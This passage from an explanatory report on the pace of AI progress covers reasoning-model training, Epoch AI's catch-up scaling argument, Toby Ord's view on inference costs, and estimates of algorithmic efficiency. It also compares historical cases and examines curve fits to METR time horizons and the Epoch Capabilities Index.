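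Globaia put the best score by late 2026 at 174. Epoch AI's straight-line fit to earlier reasoning models gives only 168 for mid-November, with a 90 per cent interval from 164 to 174. Progress was therefore at or above the top of the expected range, although Globaia's figures may come from a slightly different edition than the forecast. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a large gain on one programming benchmark, from 56.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 69.9 per cent for its successor, Fable 5.2.

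### How a model learns to reason

Reasoning training starts with a pre-trained language model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. The program scores each correct attempt 1 and each wrong one 0. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

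The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in 2025 that scores each of a model's attempts at a problem relative to the others. Alibaba later did the same with its image model. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and they have to find harder ones as it improves.

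The method does not require people to write out example solutions. During training in one DeepSeek experiment, the average length of an attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, although the scoring did not reward length. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Longer reasoning allows a model to break a problem into steps, check a result and try another approach after a mistake.

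It also increases the computation needed for each answer. An answer of 9,000 tokens takes at least 18 times as much computation as one of 500. Users can increase this further by asking for many attempts. DeepSeek's model scored 86.7 per cent on the AIME when it tried each question 64 times and gave its most frequent answer.

Two DeepSeek models give a rough estimate of what the method added. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3, an ordinary model released 25 days earlier. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. That 6.6-point gain is larger than the rise in the best score over the 15 months after GPT-4, and the reasoning training took only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training V3.

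### Epoch's argument about catch-up

Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that such gains could not continue at the same pace. The argument rests on a short period, here called catch-up scaling, when the compute for a new method grows from the amount used in a small experiment to the largest amount available.

OpenAI presented a chart in which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and it released o3 only four months after o1. The chart does not define its compute axis, but Epoch inferred that it shows reasoning training alone. On the chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25 per cent on the AIME. If that were all the compute used to train it, it would hardly have got any questions right.

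Developers disclosed little about how much compute they used for reasoning training. The article cites an estimate of 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, at a cost of about $1 million. Nvidia used about 10^23 FLOP on a comparable model, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the original base model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed less than 10^20 FLOP. The Nvidia and Microsoft figures are poor guides to o1 and o3, because both companies had first trained their models on reasoning generated by other models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that all companies were still spending little on reasoning training, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains.

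The largest training runs at the time used more than 10^26 FLOP, and their compute was growing about fourfold a year. A developer that started at R1's level and multiplied its reasoning compute by ten every three to five months would catch up with these growing runs in about 8 to 15 months. After that, its reasoning compute could grow only as fast as its total budget.

A tenfold increase every four months amounts to three tenfold increases, or a thousandfold increase, every year. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts suggest that each tenfold increase raises scores on mathematics problems by roughly the same amount. If so, the slowdown would reduce the number of these gains from three a year to 0.6.

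The article predicts slower compute growth more confidently than slower capability gains. It points out that better data and algorithms may have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slows. Progress could also stall sooner if suitable problems run out or if skills learned in mathematics don't carry over to tasks that are harder to check. Developers may spend heavily on experiments before each main training run, and nobody outside the companies knows how much.

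### Ord on the cost of longer answers

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated that using ten times as much reinforcement learning raises scores as much as tripling the compute per answer does. At that rate, ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning would equal a hundred times the compute per answer. He accepts that the training let models benefit from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, but he thinks the extra length contributed much more than the improvement in answers of the same length.

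If Ord is right, each further advance makes the model more expensive to run. A developer pays for a larger training run once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but it pays for a longer answer every time someone uses the model. Many subscribers paid around $1 a day in 2025, and Ord doubted that most people would soon pay more than $10. After that tenfold increase, answers could get longer only as fast as computing became cheaper. He expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, then weaker gains from compute unless researchers found another method.

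Some of his critics questioned how much of the gain came from length. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued that reinforcement learning also makes models much better at a fixed length. Josh You of Epoch had argued that the growth in length would happen only once, and that later gains would come from more training. Other readers objected that extra thinking time improves a model only up to a point, and that training raises that point. GPT-4, for example, would not match GPT-5 even with no limit on the length of its output. Ord replied that this was compatible with his view, since training and longer answers depend on each other. One reader also expected customers to pay far more per answer once models could complete longer and more valuable tasks.

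Ord had linked the weak returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long but receives only one verdict. This explanation also faced a mathematical objection. A constant inefficiency would multiply the compute needed for every gain by the same factor, so later gains would not become relatively harder. The inefficiency would have to grow to have that effect, and longer attempts could make it grow. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, and each tenfold increase in compute brings half the gain it otherwise would. Ord agreed that his original explanation did not quite fit and thought this one might account for much of the problem.

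### What the scores of 2026 can settle

On the simplest reading of Epoch's argument, the index's growth should have slowed by 2026. At one company, the compute used for reasoning training may have caught up with that used for pre-training even earlier. Epoch AI estimates that o3's reasoning training took about 10 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, a slide implied that the two stages had used equal amounts. According to a comment on *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another measure of progress followed the expected pattern, rising rapidly while reinforcement learning took little compute to expand and more slowly after o3. On the index, however, the lull after o3 ended within six months.

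Progress did not slow for long, which counts against any forecast in which growth in reasoning compute was the main cause of progress and ended in 2025, but this does not show what replaced that growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how much compute they use for each stage of training, so some of them may still have been catching up on reasoning compute in 2026. Grok 4's results suggest that catching up is not enough to take the lead. Epoch estimates Grok 4's total training compute at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly eight times its central estimate for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 146.9, three points below GPT-5.

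The index is an even weaker test of Ord's claim, because it does not hold the length or cost of answers constant. Epoch's data include scores for models at settings such as "high" and "xhigh", which make the model reason for longer. Five of the record holders since June 2025 are "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, the Pro versions scored between 1.8 and 3.0 points higher than the standard ones, or roughly two months of progress. But the standard versions improved too, from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 158.7 for GPT-5.5 in eight and a half months, or 12 points a year. The Pro versions' extra compute therefore explains little of the trend, though the standard versions may also have come to reason for longer.

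The two effects are slightly easier to separate in Alibaba's models. In July 2025 the company released two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter model, one that reasons at length and scores 144.8, and one that answers directly and scores 139.0. Long reasoning and the training for it therefore added about six points. The direct version also scored ten points higher than Alibaba's best downloadable model of September 2024, so models improved considerably without long reasoning. Some of that gain may still come indirectly from reasoning models, because developers often train new models on their output.

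Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in progress on three measures but none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The report suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks. If so, the fast phase partly reflects which tasks they chose to train on. The evidence is weak, because the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

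Progress is also uneven among the top models. Lee scores GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Another possible cause is AI's help with research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Help on that scale could offset slower growth in compute in late 2026, but it came too recently to explain the acceleration of 2024.

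### How much came from compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency nearly triples each year. Even so, they found that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms had.

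Later estimates of the efficiency gain are mostly higher, but they measure somewhat different things:

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | about 6 times | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 times | – |
| Epoch AI, newsletter post, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

In the studies that Epoch AI reviewed, individual estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.1 to 300 times, including their error margins. The range is wide partly because few models have both a known training budget and a score on a long-lived test, and partly because some calculations assume all companies have equally good techniques at any moment. The newsletter's author concedes that this assumption could have made the growth rate in one of his own papers up to nine times too high. In a simpler comparison,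 he notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency looks implausible if it has to come from new network designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so gains at that rate would make V3 about a million times as efficient, even though the two share the same basic architecture. Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that a few older techniques save more compute as models grow, but this accounts for only part of a gain that large.

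According to the post, better data has also played an important role. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and examples that other models generate for training. In one early case, a small model called DistilBERT learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capability with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

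None of these studies fully captures the gains from reasoning training. A rough calculation for GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows how much the split between compute and technique depends on the assumed yearly gain in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, an increase of about three times in 2.4 years. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it rose about 250-fold in that time. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 17 per cent of the combined growth and technique for 83 per cent. With a twofold yearly gain, compute's share is 41 per cent, and with a fiftyfold gain it is 11 per cent. GPT-5's training compute could be three times higher or lower than estimated. The calculation also counts any gains from GPT-5 using more compute on each answer as technique, and Ord thought those gains mattered most.

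## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Language models had a slow year before their fast years, so at least one well-known case doesn't fit the popular pattern of fast early gains and slower later ones. The table compares it with the others. Machine translation represents the early AI programs because it fits Dreyfus's description best, and chess has its own row.

| Case | Measure | Fast phase | What happened next | Likely cause | Did a later technique restart fast progress? |
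|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable image generators | voters' ratings | about 190 points a year, July 2023 to August 2024 | about 53 points a year to September 2025 | unclear, but not a ceiling | not by September 2025 |
| The image bet | prompts passed, out of five | none at first: from 0 to 2 in 19 months | all 5 in June 2025 | a new way of generating pictures and a stronger language model | probably |
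| Image classification | winning top-5 error | 0.73 halvings a year, 2012 to 2015 | 0.33 halvings a year to 2017 | faulty labels, and probably some real slowing | not before the contest ended |
| Machine translation | no regular measure | many problems solved in the first year | little progress by 1966 | only hard problems remained, then funding stopped | yes, decades later |
| Chess programs | best rating, 1984 to 2018 | no separate fast phase | a nearly straight line | faster computers and better software | no slow phase to end |
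| Self-driving cars | race distance, then public service | from 7.3 to 132 miles, 2004 to 2005 | 15 years until Waymo opened to the public | a taxi must be far more reliable than a racing car | unclear |
| Language models | Epoch Capabilities Index | none at first: 3 points a year, March 2023 to June 2024 | 26 points a year, then 11 to 15 | better training, then reasoning models | yes |

Only the downloadable image generators and the ImageNet contest show a rapid rise followed by a slower one on the same measure. The image bet and language models improved slowly at first and then faster, and chess programs improved at a nearly steady pace. Nobody measured translation or self-driving cars the same way in both periods. A desert race and a taxi service test different things, so the slowdown people remember in self-driving is mostly the gap between a good demonstration and a product.

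### Five explanations

Each of the usual explanations for a slow phase makes a prediction that the others do not:

- The measure has a ceiling. The same models should then still differ clearly on a harder test of the same skill.
- Researchers solve the easy problems first. Hard problems should then improve slowly even during the fast phase.
- Catch-up scaling ends. Each tenfold increase in compute should then add as much as before, but the increases should come less often.
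- The technique is exhausted. More compute should then add almost nothing, while a different technique does better on a similar budget.
- People choose cases in hindsight because they fit. The pattern should then be rarer in cases that someone fixed in advance.

A ceiling on scores explains the flat results on GenEval's rewritten prompts, because the same models still differed widely on the original, shorter prompts. A ceiling also explains most of the apparent sixfold slowdown on ImageNet, but probably not all of it, because object-detection scores slowed while still far from the maximum. Voters' ratings have no maximum, so the image generators' slowdown on that measure must have another cause.

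The choice of scale can also create a pattern. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey of how fast software had improved, Grace (2013) warns that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on another. When a chess program's speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises in roughly a straight line. Grace suggests choosing the measure by what one cares about. An extra percentage point of accuracy arguably adds much more to a translation program's usefulness at 90 per cent than at 30, so a program whose accuracy is rising slowly may be gaining usefulness as fast as ever.

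Ernest Davis, who later tested image models, made a careful case that easy problems get solved first. In an email that Grace reprints, he described a common pattern in language processing. An almost trivial method does fairly well; for example, assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun works 75 or 80 per cent of the time. A moderate amount of work then brings a notable improvement, a huge effort with masses of data adds a little more, and returns diminish steadily after that. Davis recalled a student's 1979 program that extracted facts from newspaper stories with about 40 per cent accuracy. Some 35 years later, the best systems scored in the mid-60s, though on different tests.

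The evidence from other fields is mixed. Oil drilling fits the pattern well. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied exploratory offshore wells drilled by BP, which uses computers to model the rock from seismic waves. With a fixed amount of computing, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out, while ten times the computing raised it by 43 points. At these rates, BP would have had to slightly more than double its computing every year to keep its success rate level. These figures cover only one company, because Thompson and colleagues dropped three others whose data were sparse or doubtful.

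Contests in Boolean satisfiability (SAT) point the other way. A SAT problem asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace compared contests held between 2007 and 2011 and found that solving speed tended to improve most on the problems that had taken longest at first. Chance may explain part of this, because if every program happens to do badly on a problem, the next attempt is likely to be faster. Results on the image prompts that Davis and Marcus wrote to be hard also point the other way, because models went from failing most of them to solving most in eight months.

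Image classification with hand-designed patterns is the clearest case of an exhausted technique. AlexNet easily beat the best such program on the same pictures, although it may also have used more compute. Word-by-word translation is another case of an exhausted technique. Ordinary language models and diffusion models don't fit this explanation, because GPT-4.5 still improved on GPT-4o and larger diffusion models still produced better pictures.

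Hindsight is harder to rule out. In the SAT contests, programs became 5 to 15 per cent faster each year, but Grace found much faster progress in surveys whose problems people had picked afterwards. She therefore trusts contests and problems singled out early more than retrospective accounts. By that standard, the image bet and the ImageNet contest are the best evidence in the table, but they show different patterns. The bet's scores rose slowly and then quickly, while the contest's error fell quickly and then more slowly. Even the contest is not a neutral choice, since it is famous largely because of AlexNet.

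### A model of catch-up scaling

Progress can slow sharply when catch-up scaling ends, even if a technique works as well as before. A simple model illustrates this, based on the reasoning in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the article behind the 2025 forecast for reasoning models. A developer first tries a new training method with 10^22 FLOP, when its largest training runs use 10^26. It raises the method's compute tenfold every four months and reaches 10^26 after 16 months. After that, the method's compute can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute, which grows fourfold a year. Each tenfold increase in the method's compute adds five points to a score that has no maximum.

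| Month | Compute (FLOP) | Score gained so far | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^22 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 10^23 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 10^24 | 10 | 15 |
| 12 | 10^25 | 15 | 15 |
| 16 | 10^26 | 20 | 15 |
| 28 | 4 × 10^26 | 23 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 26 | 3 |

Fourfold growth is 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so yearly progress falls from 15 points to 3. The first 20 points take 16 months, and the next five take another 20 months.

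The early steps also take little compute. Raising reinforcement learning from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP adds about 10 per cent to the compute of a model whose other training takes 10^26, but the next tenfold increase adds another 90 per cent. Dario Amodei, quoted by Epoch AI, said in January 2025 that companies were already working fast to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

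The total budget would probably keep growing while the new method caught up, so including that growth makes the model more realistic. If it grows fourfold a year, catching up takes 20 months instead of 16, and the two meet at about 10^27 FLOP.

Better techniques would also add to the gains before and after that point. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would increase tenfold about 3.5 times a year during the catch-up and 1.1 times a year afterwards, so progress would slow by a factor of about three instead of five. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the factor would be 2.5.

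Under the model, a chart of score against compute shows a straight line through the whole period, but the line would bend if the technique were exhausted. Outsiders can't draw this chart for recent language or image models because they don't have the leading companies' compute figures. They can only look at the dates, and the short lull after o3 doesn't settle whether the technique is exhausted.

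### The bitter lesson and its critics

If techniques do run out, they may be the ones that rely on researchers' own understanding of a task. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers tend to build this understanding into their programs. This helps at first, but progress later stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a more general method that uses far more computing. He says researchers repeat the mistake because the computing available hardly changes during a single project, though it grows enormously over a slightly longer period.

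Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and Go, where search and learning from self-play did the same about 20 years later. In a DARPA speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that needed much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computing, however much they already use.

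A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still contributing their knowledge, only in a different place. He pointed out that image classifiers of the AlexNet type recognise an object anywhere in a picture because people designed the convolutional layers to do so. Making a network learn this from examples would take many times the resources. One network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed-limit sign, an error no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. Developers could teach a network about colour by collecting more labelled pictures, but Brooks saw this as just another way for people to supply the knowledge. He wanted comparisons to count all the resources a solution uses, including energy and human design work.

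A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right. Computer-vision researchers had learned that filters trained on data work better than those designed by hand, but they were still looking for ways to build facts about geometry into their networks. In the commenter's view, built-in knowledge should rule out only wrong solutions.

Image generators support this view. Most later open models replaced the U-Net with the Transformer, which has less structure built in, but some researchers made further gains by putting the U shape back. Chess supports Sutton's account of 1997 but not his claim that built-in knowledge stalls progress. Programs that judged positions with formulas written by people kept improving for another two decades.

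Sutton's argument also does not make technique unimportant. He compares kinds of technique and predicts which kind will gain most as computing grows.

### Steady gains from exponentially more computing

Thompson and colleagues measured how much performance rose with computing in five fields. In the table, the share of variation is the portion of the differences in results that can be statistically explained by the amount of computing.

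| Field | Change with ten times the computing | Share of variation | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In each field, equal gains required multiplying computing power by the same factor. The error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power, halving the remaining error would take roughly 30,000 times as much. Progress stayed steady because computing became exponentially cheaper, and Thompson and colleagues expect progress to slow in many fields if that stops.

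The shares probably overstate computing's contribution. Computing and programming skill both grew over the same decades, so a statistical fit can attribute the effects of one to the other. Thompson and colleagues answer that experiments in these fields prove that computing improves results. American weather forecasters, for instance, let a model run for twice the usual time to see whether a computer twice as fast would help. Such tests show that computing matters, but they do not confirm the percentages. Thompson and colleagues also write in their conclusion that computing's share implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

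Chess allows a direct check. Rebel, the program from the 1990s, gained about 120 points for each tenfold increase in computing when it ran unchanged on a modern machine, and Stockfish 3 gained about 210. Both figures are below 242, perhaps partly because Thompson and colleagues measured chess computing by the number of positions a program examines per second. More efficient code raises that number even on the same computer.

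Grace had given technique more credit. In most of the areas where she could compare better algorithms with better hardware, algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the combined gain. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and she attributed roughly half of that to hardware. Some of her other examples came from people who had chosen them to show how much software had improved. AI Impacts adds that nobody has updated the findings since 2013 and that machine learning has progressed faster since then.

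In one study of chess, computing power leaves 12 per cent of the variation unexplained. In another, software accounts for about half of the gains, and in the experiment that matched Rebel against Stockfish 13, it accounts for 77 per cent. The three cover different periods, and the 12 per cent is not strictly a share of the gains, but even perfect data would not produce a single correct figure for software's share.

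### Why the credit can't be divided cleanly

Some techniques help only at large scale. Suppose an old technique scores 50 with a small computer and 60 with a large one, while a new technique scores 50 and 75. Moving from the old technique on the small computer to the new one on the large computer adds 25 points. If the computer changes first, it accounts for 10 of those points and the technique for 15. If the technique changes first, it adds nothing, and the computer accounts for all 25. Shapley values would average the two orders and give the technique 7.5 points, but switching techniques would not raise the score by that amount on either computer.

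Gundlach and colleagues estimate, for example, that the Transformer needed about 77 times less compute than the older LSTM at 2017 compute budgets, and that even an early version of it needed about 352 times less at 2023 budgets. A university with a small compute budget therefore gained much less from the Transformer than a large company did.

How much a technique saves also depends on which others a model already has. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, the savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the same improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9.

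Computing also helps people find techniques. Grace quotes an email about AlexNet from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, who called the method well established and attributed its success to very efficient code for graphics processors. The code let the team train a model in about a week on a single machine, and they spent eight months trying out improvements. That is enough time for about 35 runs in sequence on one machine, or three or four on a machine ten times slower. The tricks they found count as technique, but the team could hardly have found them without the fast hardware.

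The same problem arises with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o to a new technique, because o1 did not need much more training compute. That is reasonable for the final training run, but it leaves out the earlier experiments, and OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023.

### Smooth progress across changes of technique

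The best score can rise smoothly even when the technology behind it changes completely. According to an argument from online discussions of AI, this happens because new techniques usually start out promising in theory but poor in practice. People tinker with them for years and adopt them only when they become slightly better than the established method.

Suppose the established method scores 70 and gains 2 points a year, while a new one scores 40 and gains 10. After three and three-quarter years, both score 77.5, and users switch. The record then rises by 10 points a year instead of 2, with no jump. By the time they switch, the new method has improved by 37.5 points, none of which appeared in the record.

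Participants in the discussion cited cars, which were only a little better than horses around 1910. They also cited the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which appeared at most as a change of slope in a chart of language models' prediction error. Researchers had already added attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, to translation programs three years earlier. Another participant objected that one can learn little from smooth performance about how inventions come about, because nobody developed the car by improving horses.

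Parti and Imagen fit the argument well, since two very different methods reached almost the same FID within a month of each other. AlexNet does not fit, because the winning ImageNet error fell by more than a third in one year. Reasoning models fit only partly. Epoch AI found that its data were best described by a one-time jump combined with a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. It added that several things had changed within the same few months, including the amount of computing per answer, so the new training method may not account for all of the improvement.

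Jumps like AlexNet's may partly reflect when a technique first appears in contest results. Convolutional networks existed before the ImageNet contest, but in 2012 only one team entered one. If similar teams had entered every year, neural networks might have had a few mediocre results before winning by a smaller margin.

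## How forecasters try to tell a fast phase from a slow one

When performance improves smoothly while one technique replaces another, it is hard to predict from past results what comes next. Forecasters have still looked for signs of a coming slow phase by fitting curves to AI models' scores and by studying how earlier technologies improved.

### Why early data fit many curves

Suppose one quantity doubles at every step. Another starts at the same value and at first grows almost as fast, but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100.

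| Step | Doubling | Logistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.88 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.48 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 2.27 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 3.55 |

After four steps, the exponential and logistic curves are only 15 per cent apart. The gap reaches a factor of two between the sixth and seventh steps, just as the logistic curve passes its inflection point. The gap is about a factor of two at the inflection point for any ceiling far above the starting value.

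Measurements of AI are often less precise than a factor of two. The best-known trend comes from METR, which gives the same tasks, mostly in software and research, to people and to models. The length of a task is the time skilled people need to complete it. For each model, METR fits the formula

chance of success = 1/(1+(t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 60 minutes and b equal to 1, a model completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

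METR (2026) says the error bars on this measure have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. They are wider for recent models, because few of the tasks are long. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A single measurement this uncertain can't distinguish the two curves in the table until the logistic curve has passed its inflection point.

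A long series is more informative than a single point. It hardly matters to the long-run slope whether GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. But knowing the slope so far does not settle the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, fitted four shapes to METR's results, and all four fitted about equally well. The reanalysis gives these average dates for reaching two horizons:

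| Shape of growth in the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour steady or slightly accelerating growth. When the analyst added the older data, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

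The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. A statistician who works with METR said that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, and that METR had estimated how long the rest would take. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, the trend can appear to bend even when the models' rate of progress has not changed.

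### A curve that had already bent

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's trend had already begun to slow. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared, whereas an earlier logistic fit by METR had put it far in the future.

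They chose the curve with the smallest average squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A 10 per cent error is 16 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon and 0.4 minutes for one with a four-minute horizon. On a logarithmic scale the two errors count equally, but when they are squared in minutes, the first counts 1,600 times as much as the second, so the newest models largely determine the curve.

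The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had 340, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair, since METR had not tried to minimise squared error and the logistic curve has an extra parameter. In an earlier online dispute about METR's data, an exponential curve had six times the squared error of a rival curve, but when a critic fitted both the same way, the exponential had half the rival's error.

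Their second model treats progress as the product of two technologies:

horizon = g1*base*(1+g2*reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of an ordinary language model, and "reasoning" is what reasoning training adds. The size of each contribution is set by g1 and g2. Each ability follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the model, a product of several S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough adds a third S-curve.

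They also tried exponentials in place of the two S-curves, and the squared error rose to 2,875. But METR's plain exponential is a special case of that version, so it could have matched METR's error of 340 if they had fitted it to minimise squared error. The fitting method therefore affected these errors at least as much as the shape of the curve did.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date implies a ceiling for the first curve. METR's original estimates were about 1.5 hours for o3, released in April 2025, and 2.3 hours for GPT-5, released in August. The ceiling should be double that, between about 3 and 4.6 hours. When the paper appeared in February 2026, METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but that model is not among the 15. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR put its horizon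 at about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed at 16 hours or more.

METR had revised its set of tasks by then, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable, but the later values are still very hard to reconcile with a ceiling below five hours. A slowdown could still come later, and Ge and colleagues had offered their curves as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. A conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, makes the same claim under a firmer title and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

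### Testing curves on later scores

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them to early scores and see how well they predict later ones. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. For the index, Epoch first fitted eight kinds of curve to scores up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with the scores of the next six months. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process.

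On the three measures that sped up, using one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models gave the best predictions. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not establish an exact growth rate from the test. The main finding held when Epoch repeated the comparison with four ways of choosing which models to include, and when it removed single results.

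The test is good evidence that progress had sped up, but it was not designed to find a slow phase. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and only the two that can switch from one straight line to another could represent a slowdown. The winning pair of lines also depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, so a forecaster in early 2024, before any existed, could not have drawn the second line.

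Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks.

### The same progress on two vertical axes

The best scores on Epoch's index have risen in a fairly straight line since 2024, while a chart of METR's horizon in hours curves steeply upwards. According to an argument from online discussions of AI, both charts show the same trend on different vertical axes. METR's formula is the same kind of logistic curve as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability. Epoch reports ability directly, while METR converts it into hours, which turns steady gains into exponential growth. On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points of success.

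Hours are a strange unit of ability. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from about 5 hours to 12. If every hour represented the same amount of progress, that roughly 7-hour gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. A more natural reading is that the time people need multiplies as tasks get harder for them. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may take many times as long as an adult to do a sum, but few people would call the adult that many times more intelligent.

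The time horizon still has an advantage because it is measured in hours of work, which employers understand, unlike points on Epoch's index. For a question such as when a model could replace a week of programming, a forecaster needs hours, even if hours are a poor unit of intelligence.

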